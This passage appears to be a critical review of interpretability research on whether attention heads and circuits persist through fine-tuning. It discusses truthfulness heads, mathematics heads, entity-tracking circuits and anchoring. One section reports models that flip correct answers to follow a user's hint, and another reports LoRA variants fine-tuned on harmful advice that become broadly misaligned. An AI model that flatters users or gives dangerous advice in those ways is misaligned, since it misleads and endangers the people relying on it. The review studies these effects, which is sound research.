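The main comparisons pair a language model with variants that can also process images. Choi and colleagues compared Vicuna-7B, a chat variant of Llama 2, with LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NeXT, and Qwen2.5-7B with two multimodal Qwen models. When both models in a pair used data from the same source, their Truth Scores correlated at 0.77–0.98. When the sources differed, the correlation in the Vicuna lineage fell to 0.51–0.64. The correlation between Vicuna and the unrelated Mistral-7B was only 0.04–0.08.

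The same models agreed closely on matching data, so the fall to 0.51–0.64 must be due partly to the different examples and isn't necessarily an effect of fine-tuning. Scoring LLaVA-1.5 twice, once with each dataset, would show how much disagreement to expect from a single model.

The near-zero result for Mistral has the same explanation as before, that nothing ties the order of its heads to the order of Vicuna's. Choi and colleagues rotated Vicuna's probes to line up with Mistral's, to try to correct for the two models' different internal coordinates. The rotated probes' accuracies on Mistral correlated at 0.31 with those of Mistral's own probes, up from 0.10 before the rotation. They conclude that unrelated models partly share this ability but represent it differently.

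That conclusion is tentative. The rotation was fitted to Mistral's own probes, so some of the improvement may come from the fitting. It also keeps every head at its original position, so it can't show whether, for example, head 3 of a layer in Vicuna corresponds to head 17 in Mistral.

The Truth Score comes from a probe, so a high score doesn't show that the model uses the head to judge truth. Choi and colleagues have some evidence that the scores matter, though. TruthProbe, their method for amplifying high-scoring heads, improved results on most of their hallucination tests, while random adjustments to the heads made results worse.

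### Does small weight drift explain the inheritance?

Choi and colleagues suggest that the scores survive because fine-tuning barely changes the heads' weights. They measured weight drift as the Frobenius norm of the difference between two models' attention weights (the square root of the sum of squared differences), averaged over layers and heads. The drift was about 0.03 between Vicuna-7B and its LLaVA variants and about 1.01 between Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B. Two unrelated matrices with the same norm typically differ by $\sqrt{2}$ times that norm. If Vicuna's and Mistral's weights fit that description, a drift of 0.03 is very roughly 4% of the size of the weights.

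They call this a plausible explanation, and it is probably part of the answer. But the contrast with Mistral adds little support, because reordering Vicuna's heads alone would produce a large drift and a much lower correlation of Truth Scores.

Choi and colleagues also argue that truthful heads survive because they are in the layers that changed least. Drift is greatest in the early layers, and 16 of the top 20 truthful heads in LLaVA-1.5 are in layers 10–31. However, those are 22 of the model's 32 layers, so about 14 of 20 randomly chosen heads would be there too.

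Unchanged weights don't guarantee an unchanged role either, since training may have altered the input that a head receives from earlier layers. A better test would check, within one pair of models, whether the heads whose weights changed most also had the largest changes in Truth Score. Including the Qwen2.5 lineage would help, because the published drift figures cover only Vicuna and its variants.

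### A few heads that mathematics depends on

Ablating heads one at a time is slow when a model has over a thousand. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, found a faster way. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, they ran 100 tests. In each one they ablated a different 2% of the heads and measured accuracy on 100 grade-school word problems from the GSM8K dataset. They modelled the accuracy in test $i$ as

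$$\text{accuracy}_i \approx \beta_0 + \sum_{j \in S_i} x_j,$$

where $\beta_0$ is the accuracy of the intact model, $S_i$ is the set of ablated heads and $x_j$ is the effect of ablating head $j$. They then looked for a solution in which most of the effects are zero. The method works if only a few heads matter much and if the effects of ablating several heads roughly add up.

Across six Llama and Qwen models, ablating the top five heads reduced GSM8K accuracy by 22.8 to 60.5 percentage points. Average accuracy on four general tests fell by no more than 1.3 points. Ablating five random heads in Llama-3.1-8B reduced GSM8K accuracy by about 6 points.

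Two heads account for most of the loss in that model. An earlier study found that head 21 of layer 16 tends to attend to the first number in an arithmetic expression, and head 13 of layer 15 to the second. These heads are necessary but not sufficient, since performance was poor when Bair and colleagues kept only the heads they had selected for a task and ablated most of the others.

All six models are instruction-tuned, so the study doesn't show whether a base model and its variants depend on the same mathematics heads. Researchers could test this by ablating those two heads in the Llama-3.1-8B base model and in other models fine-tuned from it.

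If researchers compare lists of top heads, two fine-tuned variants could seem to have different mathematics heads because of measurement error alone. In Llama-3.1-8B, the top five heads from 100 compressed-sensing tests included, on average, only a third of the top five that Bair and colleagues found by ablating heads individually. With 300 tests, the figure was 53%. Ablating the same heads in both variants and comparing the loss of accuracy would avoid much of this problem.

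The results contain one hint of inheritance, but it concerns heads that many abilities need, which Bair and colleagues call universal heads. In Llama-3.1-8B these are head 31 of layer 0 and heads 29 and 31 of layer 1. All three positions are also among the four universal heads of Llama-3.2-1B, which Meta made by pruning the 8B model and training it further. Ablating head 29 of layer 1 lowers the 8B model's mathematics score by 81 points and the 1B model's by 41. As with the massive activations in Llama 2, the components easiest to recognise across related models aren't specific to one ability.

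### Does post-training recruit new heads?

Fine-tuning normally leaves the number of heads unchanged. A "new" head is one that contributed little to a task before training and matters afterwards.

In *RECAP*, Kang, Luo and colleagues (2026) looked for such heads in models that reason about images. These models sometimes turn their attention back to the image during a long written chain of reasoning. Kang and colleagues measured each head's share of the attention at those moments. Before RL, the top ten heads accounted for 34%. Their share was 38% after GRPO, a common RL method that compares several answers to the same problem and reinforces the better ones. It was 54% after RECAP, the team's own version of GRPO, which gives more credit to reasoning steps linked to these returns to the image.

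The paper concludes that RECAP concentrates the signal on existing heads and doesn't recruit new ones. The figures fit that conclusion but don't establish it, because they give the share of the top ten heads at each stage, and which ten heads those are may change between stages.

Agreement between separate training runs is better evidence of stability. Head rankings from independently trained checkpoints had a Spearman correlation of at least 0.74. Kang and colleagues attribute this to the architecture and the data, but the runs also start from the same pretrained model, so the similarity could come from that model instead.

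Another comparison in Kang and colleagues' data suggests that two variants of one base model can use different heads. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B both build on the Qwen2.5-7B language model, yet the published lists of their top ten heads have only head 3 of layer 15 in common. The lists may not be reliable, though, because Kang and colleagues describe the two models as having 32 layers of 28 heads and 28 layers of 16 heads, respectively, whereas Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers of 28 heads.

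Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) report in *Thinking Sparks!* that new attention heads emerge when models learn to write out long chains of reasoning. They compared Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, which DeepSeek trained on solutions written by its R1 reasoning model. DeepSeek started from the Qwen2.5-Math base model, not the Instruct version, so the study compares two variants of the same base model.

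Park and colleagues used EAP-IG to find a circuit for competition mathematics in each model. The DeepSeek circuit contained about two-thirds of the Qwen circuit's attention heads and all of its feed-forward blocks, plus many additional heads.

Some of that turnover may be measurement error. If the circuits were the same size, an overlap of two-thirds would correspond to a Jaccard similarity of 0.5. Méloux and colleagues got only 0.56 when they repeated a circuit search in an unchanged model, although they used different models and tasks.

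Park and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct themselves and searched for a circuit every 100 steps. SFT added many heads to the circuit, about half within the first 100 steps, and most stayed. During GRPO, a smaller number of heads entered and left the circuit as the reward rose and fell. The contrast was weaker in Llama-3.2-1B, where GRPO added many more heads after step 500.

To test whether the new heads matter, they ablated five to ten of them in the DeepSeek models, then did the same with heads that were only in the Qwen circuit. The scores below are percentages on AIME and AMC, two US mathematics competitions.

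| DeepSeek model | Heads ablated | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | None | 30.0 | 26.6 | 66.2 |
| 1.5B | New heads | 26.6 | 16.6 | 59.0 |
| 1.5B | Qwen-only heads | 30.0 | 23.3 | 53.0 |
| 7B | None | 40.0 | 43.3 | 81.9 |
| 7B | New heads | 53.3 | 46.6 | 78.3 |
| 7B | Qwen-only heads | 53.3 | 43.3 | 83.1 |

AIME has 30 problems a year, so each is worth 3.3 points. With the new heads ablated, the 1.5B model solved one fewer of the 2024 problems and the 7B model solved four more. This gives little reason to think the 7B model's reasoning depends on those heads.

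The heads that emerged during SFT had a much larger effect, and ablating about ten of them often brought scores close to zero. But this collapse may not be specific to reasoning, because ablating heads from a circuit for trivia questions also reduced every score to zero in the 1.5B DeepSeek model.

The different prompts are a more serious problem. For each model, Park and colleagues used the opening of that model's typical answer as the correct run and the opening of the other model's typical answer as the corrupted run. The Qwen circuit therefore reflects formal openings such as "To determine", while the DeepSeek circuit reflects chattier ones such as "Okay, so I have this problem". Some of the new heads may support a writing style and have little to do with mathematics.

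An experiment with Qwen3-8B shows how much the prompt can affect which heads appear in a circuit. The model can answer with or without a written chain of reasoning, using the same weights. When the reasoning was turned off, many more heads appeared in the circuit, without any training.

Some of the supposedly new heads were already active before training. Park and colleagues took the heads that emerged after 100 steps of GRPO on GSM8K and halved their outputs in the original model. The model's AIME 2024 score fell from 13.3 to 3.3, a loss of three problems, while its score on MATH, a broader set of competition problems, rose from 56 to 63. Park and colleagues contrast their findings with *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, in which fine-tuning mainly strengthened entity-tracking heads that were already active. The two results may differ less than they seem to, because a small increase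 in a head's strength during training can push its score past the cut-off for inclusion in a circuit.

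## Does the same circuit perform the task before and after fine-tuning?

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash and colleagues found a circuit for entity tracking in Llama-7B and tested it in three fine-tuned variants of the model, ablating all other attention heads. The circuit reproduced 88–97% of each variant's accuracy. They concluded that fine-tuning enhances existing mechanisms more than it alters them.

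But they also searched for circuits from scratch in two of the variants, and about 70% of the heads in those circuits weren't in the original circuit. Several papers from 2026 look at more variants and other tasks. Most find that the few most important heads stay the same, but one found large changes in models trained directly on the task.

### Tracking objects in boxes

The task is to remember which object is in which box. A prompt might begin "The key is in Box R, the lamp is in Box D" and end "Box D contains the", which the model should complete with "lamp". Each prompt lists seven boxes, so random guessing gives about 14% accuracy. The list names each object before its box, but the question names the box first, so the model can't find the same phrase earlier in the text and copy the next word.

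Vicuna-7B is a chat variant trained on user-shared conversations. Goat-7B and FLoat-7B were trained on the same arithmetic data, Goat-7B with LoRA and FLoat-7B without it. Arithmetic training raised accuracy on the box task from 66% to 82%, although the training data didn't involve boxes.

Prakash and colleagues found the circuit with path patching, a form of activation patching that changes only what one component passes to another. They ran the model on a prompt but replaced the signal along one path with the signal from a prompt with different boxes, objects and question. The score of the path is the relative change in the probability of the correct answer:

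$$\text{score} = \frac{p_{\text{patched}} - p_{\text{original}}}{p_{\text{original}}}.$$

If the probability falls from 0.6 to 0.3, the score is −0.5. The researchers started at the model's output and kept the heads with the most negative scores. Then they looked for the heads that most affected those heads, and continued backwards until they had four groups.

Information flows through the groups in the opposite order. Structure readers collect information about a statement in the list at the token that names its box. Position detectors compute the object's position in the list at the token where the question names the box again. Position transmitters carry this position to the last token, where value fetchers use it to attend to the right object and copy that object into the answer.

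The search began with 90 heads. Pruning those that contributed less than 1% to the circuit's performance left 72. A head is counted once for each group it belongs to, so the 72 include only 67 different heads, out of 1,024 in the model. The circuit also keeps every feed-forward block, so these heads are sufficient only with all of those blocks in place.

### The base circuit still works in the variants

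The table shows accuracy on the box task for each full model and for the Llama-7B circuit running inside it.

| Model | Further training | Full model | Base circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, without LoRA | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

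Random circuits of the same size scored 0–1%, far below what guessing would give, so they are an easy baseline to beat. Keeping only random heads presumably damages the model so badly that it rarely names any of the listed objects. Heads from a different task that also involves copying from the prompt would be a harder baseline.

The original circuit performs better after arithmetic training. It scores 0.73 in Goat, seven points more than in Llama-7B, while the full model gained 16 points. So a little under half of the gain appears when only the original heads are active. Some of the circuit's improvement may come from the feed-forward blocks, since each variant keeps its own.

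### Most of the variants' own circuits are new

Prakash and colleagues repeated the search in Goat and FLoat and found a circuit of 175 heads in each, which they describe as approximately a superset of the base circuit. The table gives the size of each group and the number of heads that two models share. The last column compares the two arithmetic variants and is a count from the published lists of heads.

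| Group | Llama | Goat | FLoat | Llama and Goat | Llama and FLoat | Goat and FLoat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value fetchers | 40 | 68 | 68 | 27 | 27 | 40 |
| Position transmitters | 7 | 28 | 29 | 6 | 7 | 18 |
| Position detectors | 20 | 40 | 40 | 16 | 15 | 28 |
| Structure readers | 5 | 39 | 38 | 5 | 5 | 27 |
| Total | 72 | 175 | 175 | 54 | 54 | 113 |

Each arithmetic circuit contains 54 of the 72 base heads (75%), so "superset" overstates the overlap. The other 121 heads in each circuit (69%) are new. FLoat's circuit lacks head 3 of layer 21, the base head that the paper uses to illustrate what a value fetcher does, although Goat's circuit includes it.

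The Goat and FLoat circuits share 113 of their 175 heads (65%), whereas random selections of the same size would share about eight. Heads from the base circuit are more stable than new ones. FLoat's circuit contains 44 of the 54 base heads in Goat's circuit (81%) and 69 of Goat's 121 new heads (57%). Without a repeat search in a single model, it is unclear how much of this disagreement is measurement error.

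The Goat and FLoat circuits differ in a third of their heads, but each works well in the other model. Goat's circuit has a faithfulness of 0.96 in FLoat, and FLoat's has a faithfulness of 0.93 in Goat, so different sets of heads can evidently be sufficient for the task.

The comparison of 72 heads with 175 is also weaker evidence about fine-tuning than it seems, because Prakash and colleagues chose to start the search with 90 heads in Llama-7B and 200 in the arithmetic variants. Pruning then removed 20% and 12.5% of them, respectively. Nobody knows how many heads would have remained in Llama-7B if its search had also started with 200.

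Many of the heads found only in Goat's circuit were probably already useful before any arithmetic training. When Prakash and colleagues ran Goat's circuit inside Llama-7B, it scored 0.77, while the base circuit and the full base model both scored 0.66. They suggest that the full model contains heads that work against the right answer. Leaving those heads out could explain why a circuit beats the full model, but the smaller base circuit leaves out nearly all the same heads and scores no higher than the full model. The extra 11 points more likely come from the heads that only Goat's circuit includes.

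Ablation supports the same conclusion. With all 40 value fetchers ablated, the full Llama-7B model still scored 0.19, while the circuit on its own scored zero, so other heads in the base model could perform some of the same function. FLoat still scored 0.51 with all 68 of its value fetchers ablated.

### Do the heads keep their jobs?

To find out what each group of heads does, Prakash and colleagues copied its output between prompts with different answers. Suppose one prompt puts a book, a cup and a computer in three boxes and asks what is in the third box. Another does the same with a document, a pot and a cross but asks about the first box. When the researchers copy a group's output from the book prompt into the document prompt, the model answers "computer" if those heads carry the object itself, or "cross", the third object in the document prompt, if they carry a position. A similar test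 checks whether they carry the box's label.

They used an optimisation method to find which heads in each group together produce these effects. In Llama-7B, all 40 value fetchers carry the object, while 5 of the 7 position transmitters and 14 of the 20 position detectors carry its position. The structure readers failed all three tests, so they are named only for the tokens they attend to.

"Position" here seems to mean a place in the list rather than a word count. Putting random text before the list left accuracy on the position test at 35%, but adding another statement about a box reduced it to 25%. Changing one statement to say that an object is *not* in a box reduced it to 18%, so the heads may also track what each statement means.

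In all three variants, the same sets of heads had the same kinds of effect. The value fetchers became better at supplying the right object, by about 20% in Goat. The new heads in the arithmetic circuits also fell into groups with the same functions as before.

This is good evidence that the groups keep their functions, but individual heads may change function. Five of the base model's value fetchers, including heads 3 and 28 of layer 18, are among Goat's position transmitters. In FLoat, four of the five are still value fetchers. Both groups act at the last token, and the search sorts heads into them by which paths matter most, so a small change could move a head from one group to the other. Testing those five heads one at a time in all three models would show whether their function changed.

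### Which step improved?

Prakash and colleagues introduced cross-model activation patching (CMAP), which uses two models and one prompt instead of the usual one model and two prompts. They ran Goat and Llama-7B on the same list of boxes and replaced the outputs of selected heads in Llama-7B with those of the same heads in Goat. They then repeated this with FLoat in place of Goat.

Replacing the value fetchers' outputs in Llama-7B with those from the arithmetic variants was enough to raise its accuracy to theirs. Replacing the position transmitters' outputs produced a smaller but substantial gain. These gains show that the base model can use the fine-tuned heads' outputs, even though fine-tuning could have changed how the heads encode information too much for that to work.

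The value-fetcher heads come last in the circuit and write the answer, so their outputs include every improvement made earlier in the network. Copying those outputs from a more accurate model should make the base model more accurate wherever the improvement began, so the value-fetcher result does not mean that training improved the heads themselves. *Weight Patching* distinguishes patching activations across models, which shows where a signal flows, from patching weights, which tests where training changed the computation.

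The position transmitters are more informative because they act before the answer is written and their outputs already help the base model find the right object. At least part of the improvement is therefore in the information about position, as Prakash and colleagues conclude. This improvement could come from the transmitters themselves, from heads that feed them, or from the feed-forward blocks.

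Whether a base model can use a variant's activations also depends on what the variant learned. In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) fine-tuned three models on 12 narrow tasks. They then had each base model write its answer using the variant's stored keys and values for the prompt, which attention heads use to retrieve information from earlier tokens. Habits such as always answering in German mostly transferred, but trained capabilities such as extracting records into a structured format mostly did not. Loos and Eberle suggest that these capabilities depend more on the fine-tuned weights used while the model writes the answer.

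Their method would probably transfer only some of Goat's improvement on the box task. The stored keys and values would include what Goat's position detectors computed, but Llama-7B's own value fetchers would still have to retrieve the object.

### The same algorithm on different heads

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* found that heads took over one another's roles during the pretraining of the Pythia models. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 6 of layer 4 began copying names in the "John and Mary" task after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. A head that continued sequences, for example by following "11" with "12", lost that role towards the end of training as another head became better at it.

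To check whether the algorithm had changed, Tigges and colleagues measured how much each step depended on the kind of head expected to perform it. They divided the effect of ablating those heads by the effect of ablating every head that could influence the step. This share stayed above 70% for the heads that choose the final name. For the other steps, it was generally above 50% and did not shift suddenly when individual heads changed.

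These models trained on 300 billion tokens, far more than the variants in the box study. But some variants, such as Qwen2.5-Coder, get continued pretraining on even more tokens. We can infer little from the box experiment about whether heads keep their roles through that much training.

Finding the same algorithm in two models also isn't strong evidence that one inherited it from the other. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, studied a harder version of the box task in which two boxes swap contents. In Gemma-2-9B, which doesn't share a base model with Llama-7B, they found a circuit of 38 heads that scored 89%, compared with 100% for the full model. One group of heads acts as a pointer to the right object, and a later group retrieves it, much as in Llama-7B. Oh and Demberg used the earlier study's groups as a guide when interpreting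 their own, so some of the resemblance may come from the labels, but they selected the heads independently.

Different training can also produce a different algorithm. *Seeing to Generalize* (2026) found that, in a task that requires matching a colour to a shape, text-only models relied on the positions of the two words, while image-trained models copied the colour or shape itself from one token to another.

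### Training on the task itself

The variants in the box study learned arithmetic or conversation, and entity tracking changed as a side effect. Training directly on a task may change its circuit more. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on tasks such as arithmetic and sentiment classification, and tracked each task's circuit over ten passes through the data.

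They report that the circuits changed substantially, even for a gender task on which the model's initial accuracy was above 85%. The attention parts of the circuits changed much more than the feed-forward parts. They argue that a developer who freezes part of a network based on its circuit before training may freeze components that the task would have used after training.

Their main measure is less clear than that conclusion suggests. It adds up the change in the causal effect $I$ of every connection $e$:

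$$\text{distance} = \sum_e \left|I_{\text{before}}(e) - I_{\text{after}}(e)\right|.$$

If training doubled the effect of every connection, the distance would be large even though the task would still use the same components in the same proportions. Measurement error also adds to the distance. Circuits from different samples of the same data agreed less in attention than in the feed-forward blocks, which could explain some of the difference between the two. But Chen and colleagues report that training replaced many of the critical components in the gender task, which a general increase in strength wouldn't do.

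Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, found much less change. They studied what a model does when the prompt contradicts a fact it learned in training, such as by placing a famous building in the wrong city. They trained nine variants of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct using RL, SFT and direct preference optimisation (DPO). In six of these, they ablated all 336 heads one at a time and listed the eight with the largest effect on the task.

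Each variant's top eight heads included at least seven of the starting model's top eight, so any two variants share at least six. In the 3B model, all four variants examined had the same top eight out of 576 heads. The result is most impressive for DPO, because it raised the rate at which the 1.5B model followed the prompt from 59% to 96% on a test resembling its training data. RL barely changed this behaviour, so we would expect the important heads to stay the same.

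These heads also seem specific to the task. None of them was in the top eight for a matched task that requires answering from memory. Ablating the conflict heads reduced the model's preference for the right answer, measured as a difference in token scores, by 6.76 on the conflict task but only 0.35 on the memory task. The study's focus on attention heads helps, because Li and Subramani found that feed-forward blocks make up the vast majority of what circuits for different tasks share.

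The two studies probably disagree partly because Gupta and Gupta compare only the eight strongest heads, while Chen and colleagues add up changes across the whole network. The strongest heads can stay the same while many weaker components change. Heads may also be more stable than the connections between them, which Wang and colleagues (2025) found to change considerably.

### Heads that follow a hint

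A model that would otherwise answer a question correctly may switch to a wrong option after the user writes "I think the answer is B". In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) studied this hint and three related ones, including a fake earlier answer attributed to the model. They asked whether training a model to be an assistant creates the attention heads that cause the switch or only changes how the model uses them.

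They ranked heads by how often replacing a head's output with its output from the run without the hint brought back the correct answer. In the chat variants of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, replacing the outputs of the top eight heads together reversed 69–92% of the switches across all four kinds of hint. Random sets of eight reversed at most 8%. In Qwen2.5-14B, the effect was spread over more heads, and the top eight reversed only 44%.

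The base models already follow hints in plain text. In chat format, which marks the user's and the assistant's turns, most of them rarely answer correctly even without a hint, so they have few correct answers to abandon, and assistant training appears to have created the hint-following. Adding eight ordinary dialogue turns before the question made the Llama-3.1-8B base model follow many more hints in chat format, without any further training. Restoring six heads previously found in the chat variant reversed about half of the resulting switches from correct to hinted answers.

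Gupta and colleagues also fine-tuned three new variants of that base model, each on about 200 general assistant examples without hints. All three followed hints at least about as often as a variant trained on 939,000 examples. The top eight heads from Meta's chat variant reversed 54–73% of the new variants' switches, compared with at most 3% for random heads. In variants trained on 200 code examples, the same eight heads reversed 37–58% of switches.

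The researchers found heads in one variant and intervened on them in another, a test missing from much of the work on attention heads. The test isn't completely independent, because its questions came from those that had misled Meta's variant, and some had been used to select the heads. The lower figures for code suggest that how much a model relies on these heads depends on its training.

A final RL stage increased the effect of a hint in 12 of 13 comparisons. Gupta and colleagues swapped attention patterns between the models from before and after RL in six middle layers, just below the heads that attend to the hinted option. For hints like "I think the answer is B", the swap moved each model 61–73% of the way to the other's behaviour. Much of the change therefore occurs before those heads, and the same may be true of the improvement in Goat.

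The circuit matters much less outside multiple-choice questions. When models wrote free-form answers, restoring the circuit's heads reversed only 16% of switches in Gemma-2-2b and 7% in Llama-3.1-8B. In Llama, restoring random heads reversed almost as many.

### Three variants that learned to give bad advice

Training a model on a narrow set of harmful examples can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, compared three LoRA variants of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct trained on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous recommendations about extreme sports.

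For each variant, they averaged the difference in activations between bad answers and good ones to get a direction associated with misalignment. They then copied the output of one head at a time from the variant into the starting model and measured how far this moved the activations at layer 23 towards that direction. Heads 1 and 4 of layer 21 and head 3 of layer 18 ranked in the top five for all three variants. Any two variants also shared seven of their top ten heads.

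All the top heads are in layers 17–22, just below the layer where the researchers measured the effect, so a head's position probably influenced its rank. But even if all three lists were drawn at random from the 96 heads in those six layers, we would expect only about 0.01 heads to appear in all three.

To test whether the heads matter, Haseeb and Tahir replaced the outputs of each variant's own top five heads with the starting model's outputs. The table shows how often the variants gave misaligned answers.

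| Training data | No replacement | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

This shows that each set of five heads contributes to the behaviour, but two of the five differ between variants. To test the three shared heads, the researchers transplanted their outputs from one variant into another and measured the receiving variant's preference for a bad answer over a good one. The transplanted outputs reproduced 59–119% of the effect of the receiving variant's own heads. The weakest transplant was from the medical variant to the financial one.

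This study gives unusually direct evidence on whether variants share components, because it compares their heads by location and by effect. It is also small. Haseeb and Tahir note that they used one starting model and didn't repeat the training with different random seeds. All the good and bad answers came from the medical variant, which may favour its way of writing. The replacement and transplant tests used only nine prompts, and the transplants measured preferences between fixed answers, not what the models would write themselves. The researchers also didn't show that the selected heads form a complete circuit.

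The three variants learned much the same behavior, giving dangerous advice with confidence, so comparing them is a weaker test than comparing, for example, a mathematics variant with a code variant. All three runs also used the same seed, so their LoRA matrices may have started from the same random values, which could have led training to change the same heads.

Haseeb and Tahir trained a fourth variant on harmless medical advice, but they didn't report which of its heads ranked highest. If the same three heads ranked highest there too, this kind of fine-tuning would change them whether or not the advice is harmful, so they would not be specific to misalignment.

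## Do neurons and connections survive as well as attention heads do?

Fine-tuning leaves the most important attention heads mostly the same, but neurons and connections look less stable. In one study, a base model and its chat variant shared only 12–29% of the 200 neurons that responded most to a task. Another study found that fine-tuning changed the connections in a circuit two to three times as much as the components they join.

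It's hard to say how much of this is due to fine-tuning, because neither study reports how much the results of two searches of the same unchanged model would overlap. The closest thing to such a control is in a study of how irrelevant numbers bias a model's answers, where instruction tuning changed the selected connections only slightly more than switching to a different kind of prompt did.

### Arithmetic that the base model gets wrong

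Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, object to the tasks that earlier work used. GPT-2 already gets about 98% of the "John and Mary" prompts right, so fine-tuning can barely improve it. The Llama-7B variants in the box study had trained on conversations or arithmetic, not on tracking objects. They argue that training in such cases mostly strengthens what the model already has, so the results may not apply when a developer trains a model on something it does badly.

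They therefore trained models directly on arithmetic tasks with low starting accuracy. These are the results for some of the tasks, using LoRA with a rank of 32.

| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction up to 100 | 46.9% | 97.4% |
| Addition and subtraction up to 300 | 18.3% | 80.5% |
| Addition and subtraction up to 500 | 9.9% | 69.7% |
| Multiplication and division | 39.8% | 96.3% |
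| Continuing a number sequence | 15.7% | 92.7% |
| Least common multiple | 18.8% | 92.8% |
| Evaluating a linear function | 32.0% | 98.6% |

In their main experiments, Wang and colleagues searched for a circuit in Pythia-1.4B before fine-tuning and at ten checkpoints during it, using problems kept out of the training data. The circuits were faithful even before fine-tuning, with scores above 80% on most tasks and 78% on addition and subtraction. The model got most answers wrong at that point, but a faithful circuit only has to reproduce what the full model does, including its mistakes.

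Starting accuracy can't be the whole explanation, though the argument about task choice is reasonable. Chen and colleagues found large circuit changes on a gender task that their model could already do. In Gupta and Gupta's study, DPO raised the rate of following the prompt by 37 percentage points while the top heads barely changed. The arithmetic tasks offer a better test. If low starting accuracy leads to more rewiring, the circuit for sums up to 500 should change more than the circuit for sums up to 100.

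### How EAP-IG scores a connection

EAP-IG compares the model's activations on two prompts. For addition and subtraction, the second prompt changes the operation, for example from 12 + 7 to 12 − 7. An edge's score is

$$\left|(e_{\text{corr}} - e_{\text{clean}})^{\top}\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nabla_{e_k}L\right|,$$

where $e_{\text{clean}}$ and $e_{\text{corr}}$ are the activations along the edge for the original and altered prompts, and $L$ is a measure of how far the model's output has moved. The gradient $\nabla_{e_k}L$ says how sensitive $L$ is to a small change in the activation at point $k$ on the way from one prompt to the other. Wang and colleagues used five points.

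Suppose the activation changes by 2 and the sensitivities at the five points are 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.1 and 0. Their average is 0.1, so the edge scores 0.2. If the method had used only the sensitivity at the original prompt, the edge would have scored zero and dropped out of the circuit.

Wang and colleagues kept the 5% of edges with the highest scores. The score is an absolute value, so an edge that pushed the model towards wrong answers before training and towards right answers afterwards can stay in the circuit and count as unchanged. An edge can also enter the circuit when its receiving component hasn't changed, because the sending component now responds more strongly to the altered prompt.

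### What the change rate counts

To compare edges with nodes (the components they connect), Wang and colleagues calculated a change rate for each:

$$\text{change rate} = \frac{\text{average number of changes per step}}{\text{number in the initial circuit}}.$$

From one checkpoint to the next, edges changed at two to three times the rate of nodes in the three highlighted tasks. Most of the edge changes were in the middle layers, with few in the early ones, and the number of changes fell as training went on.

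Edges also changed more than nodes when Wang and colleagues trained all the weights, when they used two methods besides LoRA that train few parameters, and when they tested GPT-Neo-2.7B and OPT-6.7B. OPT-6.7B, the largest model, had the highest change rates.

But the formula gives the average change per step, not the difference between the first circuit and the last. For example, if 50 edges leave a circuit of 1,000 edges and 50 others enter at each of ten steps, the change rate is 10%. If 50 different original edges leave permanently at each step, half of the original circuit is gone by the end. If the same 50 edges leave and return on alternate steps, the final circuit is identical to the first.

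We should also expect edges to change at a higher rate than nodes because of how the circuit is built. A component stays in a circuit as long as at least one of its edges does. Pythia-1.4B has about 400 heads and feed-forward blocks but at least 80,000 edges, so a circuit with 5% of the edges has around ten for every component in the model. A head could lose nine of its ten edges and still count as unchanged. The ratio of two or three therefore doesn't show that training tends to alter connections rather than components. The ratio might even be surprisingly low, which could happen if many components had only one or two edges in the circuit.

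The share of the original edges still present at the end of training would be more informative. Wang and colleagues count shared edges to compare tasks. Of the 1,000 highest-scoring edges for addition and subtraction, 357 were also in the top 1,000 for multiplication and division, and 286 were in the top 1,000 for number sequences. Counting the edges shared before and after training on one task would show whether training changes a circuit more than switching to a different kind of arithmetic does.

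They also already have most of the data for a second baseline. To check that their circuits were robust, they altered between 10% and 90% of the problems, searched for the circuit again in the same model, and calculated the Jaccard similarity of the two sets of edges. The similarity was much higher in the pretrained and fine-tuned models than in a randomly initialised one, which suggests that the circuits aren't arbitrary. Comparing these values with the similarity between the circuits before and after training would show how much of the change exceeds what new problems alone would cause.

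All of these results compare a base model with a fine-tuned version of it. Wang and colleagues also trained several variants of the same base model on the same task with different methods, so they could compare the final circuits with one another. That comparison would show whether separate training runs arrive at the same connections, which is closer to what developers care about.

### Base and chat circuits for the same bias

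*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman, 2026) compared edges directly. It studied anchoring, the tendency of people and language models to shift an estimate towards an irrelevant number they have just seen. Before one question, whose right answer is 27 days, a sentence about a slot machine mentions either 15 or 49. The model chooses from nine answers, including the right one and both anchors. A control prompt replaces the number with a string of Xs.

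They measured how strongly the model preferred the right answer to the anchor:

$$m = \text{score}(\text{correct answer}) - \text{score}(\text{anchor}).$$

They then used EAP-IG to find the edges that account for the drop in $m$ when the anchor appears. They did this for low and high anchors in Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and their chat variants.

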